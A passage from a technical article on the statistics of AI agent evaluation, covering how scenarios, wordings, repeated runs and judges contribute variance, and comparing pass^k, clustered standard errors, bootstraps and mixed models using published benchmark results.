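The lowest figures differ from the others because they measure how much chance changes an average score rather than individual results. Suppose the shop sends all 200 messages on each of five days. Each day, the agent will by chance do better than usual on some messages and worse on others, and these differences largely cancel in the day's average. Chance accounts for 0.08 of the total variance of 0.21 in individual results, or 38%, but the variance it causes in the daily average is only 0.08/200 = 0.0004, about 0.2% of the same total.

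The repeat effect in *ReasonBENCH* is of the first kind, a shift in the whole run. Chance differences on single problems mostly end up in the unexplained variance, which was 26.7% for models and 24.8% for strategies. That share may also contain other things, so it does not give the exact size of the rollout component, which could be far larger than 1%. Potamitis and colleagues also pooled strong and weak systems and easy and hard tests, and the large gaps between them increase the total variance and shrink every other share.

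Tests that look at one system at a time disagree partly because their mix of difficulty differs. Rollout variance is greatest when the chance of success is near 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. In the programming test, an average of 79.7% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. Only half of the GLM-5.1 agent's 32 combinations had the same outcome in every run.

The variance between scenarios also depends on the metric. One metric in *EVA-Bench* scores how promptly the agent replies and whether it interrupts. This probably depends more on how the conversation unfolds than on whether the caller wants to rebook a flight or change a seat, which would leave little variance between scenarios.

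Temperature is a less certain explanation. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 and warn that higher settings could produce more variation between runs. They also expect the variation to approach zero as the temperature does, but Bjarnason and colleagues and Potamitis and colleagues did not find that it shrank at zero. Each program in the LeetCode test was a single answer, whereas an agent takes many steps, so a rounding difference has more chances to change what it does.

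### Agents with the same average and different consistency

The rollout component matters even when it contributes little to the standard error. An agent that always fails the same 30% of scenarios scores 70%, and so does one that fails each scenario 30% of the time. The shop could route the scenarios the first agent fails to human staff, but it can't predict which of the second agent's customers will have a problem.

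This difference shows up in *pass^k*, the chance that all k rollouts succeed, and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one does. With five rollouts, the consistent agent scores 70% on both. The erratic one has a pass^5 of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%.

A high pass@k is useful if someone can recognise a successful attempt and discard the others. A programmer with good tests can run a coding agent five times and keep the version that passes. The shop can't do this with refunds, because the money from a wrong attempt has already left its account. It needs the agent to get the refund right every time, so pass^k is the better measure.

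For two rollouts, pass@2 and pass^2 follow from the variance components. If a message has success probability q, the chance that one run succeeds and the other fails is 2q(1 − q). The average of q(1 − q) across messages is σ²_R, so the gap between pass@2 and pass^2 is always 2σ²_R. For the shop, this gap is 16 points (78% and 62%). For larger k, the result also depends on how the success probabilities are distributed across messages. If they follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the shop's agent has a pass^5 of about 52% and a pass@5 of about 85%.

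Real agents show similar gaps.

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GLM-5.1 agent, *AgentLens* automatic checks | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but fewer than one in six in all five (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues report a largest gap of 24.9 points between best-case and worst-case performance. In their detailed results, however, that figure is the largest gain from a single attempt to pass@5, by Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

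An agent can also look stable on average while being unreliable on particular tasks. The GLM-5.1 agent's overall quality score, which combines the automatic checks with five grades from a model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 over the five runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. The same runs produced the 16 combinations with mixed results, which a developer who saw only the quality score would have little reason to suspect.

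Two methods of estimating pass^k can give different results from the same runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of one message. Bjarnason and colleagues would estimate pass^5 as the share of five-run subsets that contain only successes, which is 56 of 252, or 22%. *EVA-Bench* would raise the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. With few trials, this second method overstates consistency. If the agent's true chance of success on a scenario is 50%, pass^5 is 3%, but the fifth power of the rate observed in five trials averages 11%.

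The median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 on the combined accuracy measure in *EVA-Bench* was 44 points, and this bias means the true gap is probably larger. Ranking agents by consistency instead of average accuracy might also change which one looks best. The agent with the highest average accuracy, which combines separate speech and language models around GPT-5.4, passed 50.4% of trials and had a pass^5 of 21.7%. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which works directly with audio, passed 46.7% but had a pass^5 of 28.3%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain.

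All these figures describe repeated attempts in nearly the same circumstances. If five customers with the same problem each write their own message, wording affects the results too. The probability that the shop's agent serves two such customers correctly is 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59, compared with 0.62 when both send the same text.

### Rescoring finished runs

When a model grades the results, score differences between repeated runs can come from the agent or the judge. An evaluator can isolate the judge's share of this variance by saving the trajectories and having the judge score them again. The agent's behaviour is then fixed, so any change in score comes from the judge.

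In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole evaluation three times for two agents that read images and act on them with tools, for example by comparing photographs of products and filling a shopping basket. They also separately rescored one set of finished trajectories three times. The benchmark has 258 scenarios, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet decides whether each run succeeded. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate in percentage points.

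| Agent's model | Whole evaluation repeated | Same trajectories rescored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

A full repeat includes the judge's inconsistency, so subtracting the judge's variance from the total variance should leave the agent's. For GPT-5.4 this gives 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. For Kimi 2.6 it gives −0.13, but a variance cannot be negative.

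The negative result comes from having only three repeats, which are too few to show whether the agent or the judge contributed more variance. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, or from 0.4 to 4.4 points for Kimi 2.6's full repeats. *EVA-Bench* separated the two sources in a larger analysis and found that trials varied significantly more than repeated verdicts in all 16 combinations of agent and metric it tested.

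Rescoring also cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. Ma and colleagues asked three experts to assess 100 trajectories. A majority of the experts passed 44, while the judge passed 34. When Gemini 3.0 Flash replaced Claude as the judge, GPT-5.4's score on the same trajectories rose from 41.5% to 46.4%, a rise of about five times the standard deviation from rescoring. A judge that is consistently too strict shifts the whole score, just as a shared template does. Similarly, if someone had entered €52 as the correct refund for the kettle, the shop's checker would score every rollout against the wrong amount.

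### Runs that share a fault

The formula for the standard error divides σ²_R by the total number of runs, which is correct only if the runs are independent. If a provider stored its reply to a request and returned the same text each time the request was repeated, five rollouts would be five copies of one, and the agent would appear perfectly consistent. Zhou and colleagues note that such caching, or gradual changes in a provider's service, could violate their assumption of independence. They sent all five runs of a problem in one batch and don't know the order in which the provider processed them, so they could not check for changes over time.

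A fault in the service used to reach a model can affect nearly every run. Kimi K2.6 came last in the *AgentLens* ranking, with a quality score of 28.1. Of 21 written reviews of its tool use, 20 reported tool calls that the system could not read, and Podivilov and colleagues traced the problem to the service, OpenRouter. More runs through OpenRouter would have given a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that service, which is the wrong quantity unless the aim was to test that combination.

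Even without an obvious fault, results can depend on where a model runs. The GLM-5.1 agent had an average quality score of 67.3 when Podivilov and colleagues hosted the model themselves, and 60.6 in a run through OpenRouter. This 6.7-point gap is far larger than the standard deviation of the five self-hosted runs, which was 0.94. The two setups may have differed in more than the server, but repeating runs on only one of them could not have revealed any difference between them.

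The shop has the same problem if it makes all 1,000 runs in one afternoon. Suppose the load on the provider's servers makes the agent's success rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, another invented figure. The shop would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points for its fixed set of messages, but the correct figure would be 3.1 points because every run shares that day's conditions. If it sent each message once a day for five days, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points with the same number of runs, and the daily averages would show how much the service had changed.

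## Separating the three sources in data

The shop would not know its components of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.08 in advance. It would have to estimate them from its results, and the test's design determines which ones it can estimate.

### Which designs separate which components

| Scenarios | Wordings per scenario | Rollouts per wording | What the evaluator can estimate | Values for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
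| Many | 1 | 1 | the total only | 0.21 |
| Many | 1 | 2 or more | scenarios and wordings combined; rollouts | 0.13; 0.08 |
| Many | 2 or more | 1 | scenarios; wordings and rollouts combined | 0.10; 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 or more | 2 or more | wordings and rollouts in that scenario | depends on the scenario |
| Many | 2 or more | 2 or more | all three | 0.10; 0.03; 0.08 |

If the agent fails all five runs of the only message about a lost parcel, the situation may be hard or the message may be badly phrased. With several wordings run once each, the evaluator can't separate phrasing from chance, so the prompt component that Romanou and colleagues report is an upper bound. More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 10,000 scenarios, two wordings each and one run per wording, the shop would estimate the combined variance of 0.11 very precisely but still couldn't divide it between phrasing and chance.

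Comparisons of several models have the same problem. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, one answer per model and question can't show whether a model is unusually weak on that question or gave a bad answer by chance.

The shop could estimate σ²_R by repeating only a random selection of its 200 messages, because σ²_R is an average over wordings.

### Nested analysis of variance, step by step

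Nested analysis of variance measures the spread at each level, then subtracts the part that comes from the levels below. Suppose the four kettle messages succeed in 3, 5, 5 and 3 of their five runs, or 60%, 100%, 100% and 60%.

The first step is to measure chance. For a message with three successes, the squared distances from 0.6 add up to 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.2. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.30. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the runs are closer to their own average than to the true success rate. The messages that always succeed have a variance of zero, so the average over the four messages is 0.15.

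The second step is to measure the spread between messages. Each rate differs from the scenario's average of 0.8 by 0.2, so the variance of the four rates is 4 × 0.2² / 3 = 0.053. Chance accounts for 0.15/5 = 0.03 of this, because each rate is the average of only five runs, which leaves about 0.023 for wording.

In the third step, the evaluator estimates the variance due to scenarios by calculating the variance of the 50 scenario averages and subtracting the part contributed by wordings and rollouts.

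Statisticians usually write these steps in terms of *mean squares*. A mean square is the variance of the averages at one level, multiplied by the number of runs in each average. Its *degrees of freedom* are the number of independent differences used to calculate it.

| Level | Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value | Value for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | variance among runs of one message | SW(R − 1) = 800 | σ²_R | 0.08 |
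| Wordings | R × variance among message averages in one scenario | S(W − 1) = 150 | σ²_R + Rσ²_W | 0.08 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.23 |
| Scenarios | RW × variance among scenario averages | S − 1 = 49 | σ²_R + Rσ²_W + RWσ²_S | 0.23 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.23 |

To recover the components, the evaluator works upwards from the first row:

σ²_R = 0.08

σ²_W = (0.23 − 0.08)/5 = 0.03

σ²_S = (2.23 − 0.23)/20 = 0.10

In a real test, the evaluator would put the observed mean squares, which would differ somewhat from their expected values, into the same equations. This *method of moments* doesn't require normally distributed effects, so it works for pass/fail results.

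Dividing the scenario mean square by the number of runs gives the variance of the shop's score, 2.23/1,000 = 0.00223. The shop could therefore calculate its standard error for new scenarios without separating the components. It needs the separate components to answer the narrower questions about its existing scenarios or to predict how a different design would perform.

### Imprecise and negative estimates

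The precision of a component's estimate depends mainly on how many levels of that source the evaluator sampled. If the effects were roughly normal and the shop's mean squares equalled their expected values, the 95% intervals would run from 0.07 to 0.16 for scenarios, 0.02 to 0.04 for wordings and 0.07 to 0.09 for rollouts. The scenario estimate is the least certain because the test has 1,000 runs but only 50 scenarios.

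With ten scenarios, the interval for σ²_S would run from 0.04 to 0.36. The upper end is impossible because the variance of a pass/fail result can't exceed 0.25, so the normal approximation doesn't hold here. Still, the width of the interval shows that ten scenarios give a very imprecise estimate of how much scenarios vary. There are often even fewer shared templates. A variance calculated from four values has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it.

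Subtracting one mean square from another can also give a negative estimate of a variance component, as subtracting the judge's variance did for Kimi 2.6. Suppose the shop ran a small pilot with ten scenarios, two wordings each and two rollouts per wording. The expected mean squares would be 0.08 for rollouts and 0.08 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.14 for wordings. If the effects are again roughly normal, so few runs would give a wording mean square below the rollout mean square in nearly one in five such pilots. The shop would then get a negative estimate for the wording component, even though its true value is 0.03.

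A slightly negative estimate means the component is too small for the test to distinguish from zero. Reporting it as zero is reasonable for a single agent, provided the evaluator also reports the interval. But an evaluator averaging the component over 20 agents should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros removes errors in only one direction and makes the average too high.

A large negative estimate of a variance component from plenty of data suggests that the runs are not independent. For example, if the shop's database is not reset between runs, one successful refund could make the next run of the same scenario fail. Runs of the same scenario would then differ more than independent runs do, and the estimated scenario or wording component could fall below zero.

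### Unequal numbers of runs

The equations above assume that every scenario has the same number of wordings and every wording has the same number of rollouts. Crashed runs and limited budgets often make these numbers unequal.

The rollout component is easy to adjust for unequal numbers of runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* weights each task's variance by its number of runs minus one. If one message has five runs with a variance of 0.30 and another has two runs with a variance of 0.50, the pooled estimate is (4 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.50)/5 = 0.34. A simple average would be 0.40, because it gives the variance from two runs as much weight as the variance from five.

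The higher levels are harder to estimate because no single value of R or W fits the equations. Evaluators then usually fit a mixed model by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which finds the variance components that make the observed differences most probable and accounts for the average being an estimate too. With complete, balanced data and no negative estimates, REML gives the same answers as the mean squares. *EVA-Bench* used REML for its voice agents.

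The reason a run is missing also matters. If the agent tends to time out on difficult requests, deleting those runs raises the score and hides part of the difference between scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* counts a timeout as a wrong answer because the user would not have received an answer.

Public leaderboards can have gaps that no estimation method can fill. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to measure how much rankings depend on the model, the tasks and the harness. In their data for USACO, a programming benchmark, 13 models and two harnesses appear in only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both harnesses. Almost all the evidence on the difference between the harnesses comes from that model. Their Bayesian analysis combines the data with prior assumptions about the size of each variance component.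 They point out that such assumptions can produce an estimate where the data are weak, but can't replace missing connections between models and harnesses.

Repeated runs of the same task, model and harness are also rare in these data, so Hardy and colleagues can't separate chance from the effects of particular combinations of the three. They don't estimate a wording component.

### Components in probabilities and in log-odds

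Many analyses of pass/fail results use a *logistic mixed model*, which adds the scenario and wording effects to the log-odds of success instead of to the probability of success, p. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at a 50% success rate, 1 at about 73% and 4 at about 98%.

The same agent can look very different on the two scales. In the table, each of two invented agents faces one scenario with two equally common wordings that are two log-odds units apart.

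| Log-odds for the two wordings | Success rates | Wording component (probability) | Share of variance (probability) | Wording component (log-odds) | Share of variance (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 27% and 73% | 0.053 | 21% | 1 | 23% |
| 2 and 4 | 88% and 98% | 0.003 | 4% | 1 | 23% |

The agents are equally sensitive to wording on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale the second agent's wording component is about a twentieth of the first's, because the second agent succeeds most of the time with either wording.

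The log-odds shares also depend on a convention: analysts, including Hardy and colleagues, usually assign chance a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. They do this because a logistic model has no separate rollout component to estimate; chance enters when the probability turns into a success or failure. An evaluator therefore has to convert log-odds components before using them in the formula for the standard error of a success rate. One way is to simulate many scenarios and wordings from the fitted model, convert each simulated log-odds value into a probability, and calculate the variance components of those probabilities.

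*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analyzes the general-knowledge test MMLU and attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompts under an ordinary linear model and 6.1% under a logistic one. Differences between questions account for most of the variance in both models. The linear model's probability scale is the right one for predicting how much a success rate will vary. The logistic model's log-odds scale is more useful for comparing how sensitive two agents are to wording when their success rates are very different.

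### What an agent's intraclass correlation includes

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends reporting accuracy together with the intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency. The intraclass correlation here is the share of variance that lies between tasks.

The study used two tests, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions have three levels of difficulty and may require web browsing, calculation or other tools. FRAMES questions require combining information from several documents. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, each answered all 165 GAIA questions and a random 50 FRAMES questions 64 times. The last column follows from the published correlation and the published variance between tasks, but is not in the paper.

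| Test | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Variance between trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 |
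| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 |

Each question had one wording, so the variance between tasks includes the effects of both scenario and wording. With one message per scenario, the shop would likewise get 0.62 instead of 0.48.

A higher correlation does not necessarily mean a more consistent agent, though the paper treats it as a sign of one. At level 3, GPT-5's correlation was twice GPT-4o's, yet its results also varied more than twice as much from trial to trial. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, which left little room for variation between questions or trials. GPT-5 could answer some questions reliably and others hardly ever, and this spread in difficulty raised its correlation. The paper therefore seems mistaken in advising readers to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also improves. Whether a gain is real depends on the standard error of the difference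 between the two agents.

The published correlations also fall as the number of trials grows. The paper says that using only a few trials overestimates the variance between questions, and concludes that the correlation settles after 8 to 16 trials on levels 1 and 2 and about 32 on level 3. Most of the fall occurs because the paper's formula uses the raw variance of the task averages without subtracting the variance between trials divided by the number of trials. The "expected" columns below show the correlations that this error alone would produce, calculated from the 64-trial figure.

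| Trials per question | Level 2, published | Level 2, expected | Level 3, published | Level 3, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.382 | 0.402 |
| 8 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| 16 | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.322 | 0.326 |
| 64 | 0.662 | – | 0.304 | – |

In these GPT-4o results, the expected values are very close for level 2 and somewhat too high for level 3, which has only 26 questions. Subtracting the chance part, as in the second step of the kettle calculation, would largely remove the error even with two trials. More trials would make the estimate more precise, but an evaluator doesn't need 32 just to avoid this bias.

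### Studies that vary both the wording and the run

No study of agents seems to have estimated all three variance components from repeated runs of several wordings, although the literature is new and one may exist. The closest studies either tested something other than agents or did not report the components.

The MMLU analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error* has the structure needed to separate the three sources. Three models answered 200 questions with four prompt variants, at three temperatures, eight times each. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the variants. The paper attributes 2.7% of the variance of the average score to prompts. Averaging largely cancels chance differences between single answers, so this share can't be compared directly with the shop's 0.03 out of 0.21.

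The study also shows how much the result depends on which prompts count as wordings of the same task. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. The study excluded this variant because its answer format differed. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) repeated each prompt far more often but used only one task. The study asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas, and the study also counted the ideas in each response (fluency).

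| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of one model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is the remainder after subtracting the other three published shares.) An evaluator testing one model would leave out the first row. Prompts and combinations together would then account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in fluency. With the same models and prompts, results can therefore look very sensitive to the prompt or mostly due to chance, depending on what the evaluator measures.

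The 36.4% for originality includes the effect of different prompting strategies, so it does not estimate the effect of paraphrasing alone. Five of the prompts used such strategies, for example telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or asking it to avoid generic ideas. The four prompts with minor changes, including a rewording and added typos, gave about the same originality as the baseline. A study of ordinary customer messages would need many prompts like those four and few like the persona prompt.

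The published interval for the 36.4%, from 35.8% to 37.1%, is also too narrow for any claim about prompts in general. Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs within each combination of model and prompt, so it shows how the share would change if the same ten prompts were run again. Ten other prompts could give a very different share. A variance estimated from ten values has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to more than three times it. The study used only one task, so it can't estimate a scenario component either.

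*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) crossed changes in wording with repeated runs for agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each worked in two harnesses on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task's request had an original version, a lightly changed one (with synonyms or a different date format, for example) and a more heavily changed one, which could add irrelevant details or corrections partway through. Each version ran twice, with and without simulated tool failures.

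Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the unchanged requests to 88.1% with the heavily changed ones. Gupta reports success rates but no variance components, and the average doesn't show how many tasks became harder. Each percentage comes from 160 runs, eight on each of 20 tasks, so the fall amounts to 14 more failures. Two tasks that went from always succeeding to nearly always failing could account for all 14, but so could a slightly lower chance of success on every task. Per-task results would distinguish these two cases, though any estimate of the variance components from 20 tasks would be rough. The heavier changes were also chosen to make the requests harder, rather than sampled at random from the ways users write.

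Rabanser and colleagues collected more suitable data, with five runs and five paraphrases of each task. They tested 15 models on the 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Models differed considerably in how sensitive they were to the paraphrases, but most coped well with simulated tool failures and changes in data format.

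Their prompt score is the average accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the average accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Gains and losses on different tasks cancel, so the score measures a shift in the average rather than a wording component. The cap also biases the score slightly downward, because it removes only upward errors. If paraphrasing had no effect on average and chance gave the ratio a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score would be 0.98 instead of 1.

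Their score for consistent outcomes, by contrast, measures a rollout component on a different scale. For each task, it doubles the success rate, subtracts 1 and squares the result, so a task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. Averaged over tasks, the score equals 1 − 4σ²_R when the success rates are known exactly, which gives 0.68 for the shop. With five runs per task, it would average about 0.74, because five runs tend to vary less than the underlying success rate implies.

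The same design could give a rough estimate of the wording component. Repeating the original request measures σ²_R, and running each paraphrase once measures σ²_W + σ²_R. Subtracting the first from the second leaves σ²_W, which for the shop would be 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03. The method assumes that results vary by chance as much with the original wording as with the paraphrases, which may be false if the benchmark's requests are unusually clear. It also needs many tasks. With the shop's components, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.04 for 26 tasks, which is larger than the wording component, and about ±0.015 for 165 tasks.

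## Building an interval for one agent and for a difference

For a claim about new scenarios, the shop can compute an interval around its 70% from the 50 scenario averages alone, without estimating any variance component.

### From 1,000 runs to 50 averages

The simplest valid method has four steps:

1. Average all 20 runs of each scenario, whatever their wording.
2. Take the standard deviation of the 50 averages.
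3. Divide it by √50 to get the standard error.
4. Multiply the standard error by the value from the t distribution with 49 degrees of freedom, which is 2.01, to get the margin on either side of the score.

For the shop, the standard deviation should be about 0.334. The standard error is then 0.334/√50 = 0.047, which matches the 4.7 points calculated from the three components, and the interval is 70% ± 9.5 points.

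The two calculations agree because the spread among scenario averages already includes the variance from scenarios, wordings and rollouts in the right proportions. The variance of a scenario average is 0.10 + 0.03/4 + 0.08/20 = 0.1115, which gives a standard deviation of 0.334. The method requires scenarios to be independent of one another, but the runs within a scenario can be correlated in any way.

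If the scenarios come in families, the interval is built from family averages instead of scenario averages. With ten policy documents of five scenarios each, the shop would average the 100 runs for each document and use nine degrees of freedom. The 8.4-point standard error from the earlier example would then give an interval of ±19 points.

Miller's clustered standard error reaches nearly the same result from the individual runs. It starts with the variance for independent runs and adds a term for every pair of runs in the same cluster:

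SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of runs, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs i and j from the same cluster. Two failures of the kettle scenario are each 0.7 below the average, so each ordering of the pair adds 0.49 to the sum. A failure paired with a success adds a negative amount. If runs in a cluster agree no more often than other runs do, the sum is close to zero.

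The size of the correction depends on how many results share a cluster and how closely they agree. The correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. Miller found that it raised the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, and by 88% on MGSM, which translates each maths question into several languages.

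When every scenario has the same number of runs, the clustered formula divides the sum of the squared deviations of the scenario averages by about S², while the four-step method divides it by S(S − 1). With 50 scenarios, this makes the clustered standard error 1% smaller. With ten scenarios, the smaller standard error and the usual multiplier of 1.96 together make the interval 18% narrower than the one from the t distribution, so an evaluator with few scenarios should use the four-step method.

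### Resampling scenarios, or everything

The *bootstrap* simulates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the existing results. A computer draws 50 scenarios at random from the shop's 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 runs of each scenario drawn and calculates the score. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average unless the sampling scheme is complicated. It is more useful for measures with no simple formula for the standard error, such as pass^5.

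Some evaluators resample scenarios, then wordings within each scenario drawn, then rollouts within each wording. This counts some of the variance twice, because the scenario averages already differ partly due to wording and chance, and the later steps add that variation again. For the shop, the standard error would be 4.9 points instead of 4.7. If chance accounted for most of the variance, with components of 0.02 for scenarios, 0.03 for wordings and 0.16 for chance, the standard error would be about 3.3 points instead of 2.7.

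Counting the rollout variance twice may also explain a small discrepancy in the programming results of Zhou and colleagues, who resampled both problems and runs. Their formula predicted intervals 1.99 times as wide as those for independent runs, but the bootstrap gave 2.05. With their median correlation and five runs per problem, this double counting alone would raise the ratio to between 2.03 and 2.05.

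*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares the two kinds of bootstrap on simulated data. A classifier with an average accuracy of 90% labelled texts written by 5 to 50 people. The people correspond to scenarios. With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, resampling whole people gave intervals that contained the true accuracy 91.7% of the time. Resampling texts as well raised this to 94.7%. With only about three texts per person, resampling both people and texts made the intervals too wide.

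Resampling at every level did well with 30 texts because two errors offset each other. A bootstrap of 20 whole clusters gives an interval about 9% too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few clusters. Resampling within the clusters as well counts some of the variance twice, which widens the interval. By a rough calculation, the result is about the right width with 30 texts per person but about 12% too wide with three, so an evaluator can't rely on the errors cancelling in another design.

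Leaving out the scenario level does far more harm. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this for agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 apps and 387 task templates, such as sending a certain amount to a certain person. Each template has many configurations, which differ in the stored data, the visual theme and the opening screen. In simulations based on the benchmark's results, the 95% intervals contained the true score this often:

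| What the bootstrap resampled | Share of intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and task templates | 95% |

They never resample the apps, because they regard the 15 as a chosen set. Even the third interval therefore applies to new tasks in these apps, not to phone apps in general.

The table below applies each method to the shop's test, assuming that the observed variances equal their expected values.

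| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All runs treated as independent | 1.4 | 70% ± 2.8 points |
| Scenario averages with a t value | 4.7 | 70% ± 9.5 points |
| Clustered standard error with 1.96 | 4.7 | 70% ± 9.2 points |
| Bootstrap of whole scenarios | 4.7 | about 70% ± 9.2 points |
| Bootstrap at every level | 4.9 | about 70% ± 9.6 points |

With 50 scenarios, the last four are interchangeable for practical purposes.

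### What a statistical model adds

A logistic mixed model can produce an interval too, once the evaluator converts its estimates from log-odds to success rates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) compared this approach with simpler ones, using simulations and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

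The NIST report gives intervals for both benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). The simple method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The "regression-free" method averages several trials of each question and uses a formula suited to the type of accuracy being estimated. NIST's summary compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond.

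| Target | Simple average | Regression-free method | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | much too wide | valid and narrower | not shown |
| Generalized accuracy | valid, widest | valid, narrower | narrowest |

The methods gave similar accuracy estimates. The simple interval is too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions because it includes the variance from drawing new questions. In the earlier example of 50 messages run once each, the standard error was 6.5 points for new scenarios and 4.0 for those messages alone. Some pairs of models can also differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on questions of that kind in general.

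The mixed model's narrower interval depends on extra assumptions, typically that question difficulty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale. NIST says that the gain holds when the model is well specified, and that fitting one gives evaluators some ways to check whether it is. The mixed model also describes the benchmark itself. The tested LLMs averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the table task gave more consistent results across trials of the same question but varied more from question to question.

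A *Bayesian hierarchical model* adds a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the spread between scenarios, and pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Suppose that the success rates of the shop's messages follow a beta distribution with the mean of 0.70 and variance of 0.13 implied by its components. If a message fails its only run, its estimated success rate is 27% instead of 0%. After five failures in five runs, the estimate falls to 8%.

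Two papers from workshops at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 apply such models to agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods: ordinary intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a bootstrap of clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models. It tests them on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, and on the agent benchmark it also varies how much data each method receives. The first two methods ignore the grouping, and their biased estimates could make models appear significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates on the agent benchmark shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

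A stable estimate is an advantage only if it is close to the truth, and a strong prior can keep an estimate stable but wrong by overriding the data. The paper reports less bias for the Bayesian models on the question-answering benchmarks, but only greater stability on the agent benchmark. The method is still attractive when an evaluator has only a few scenarios and good reasons for the prior.

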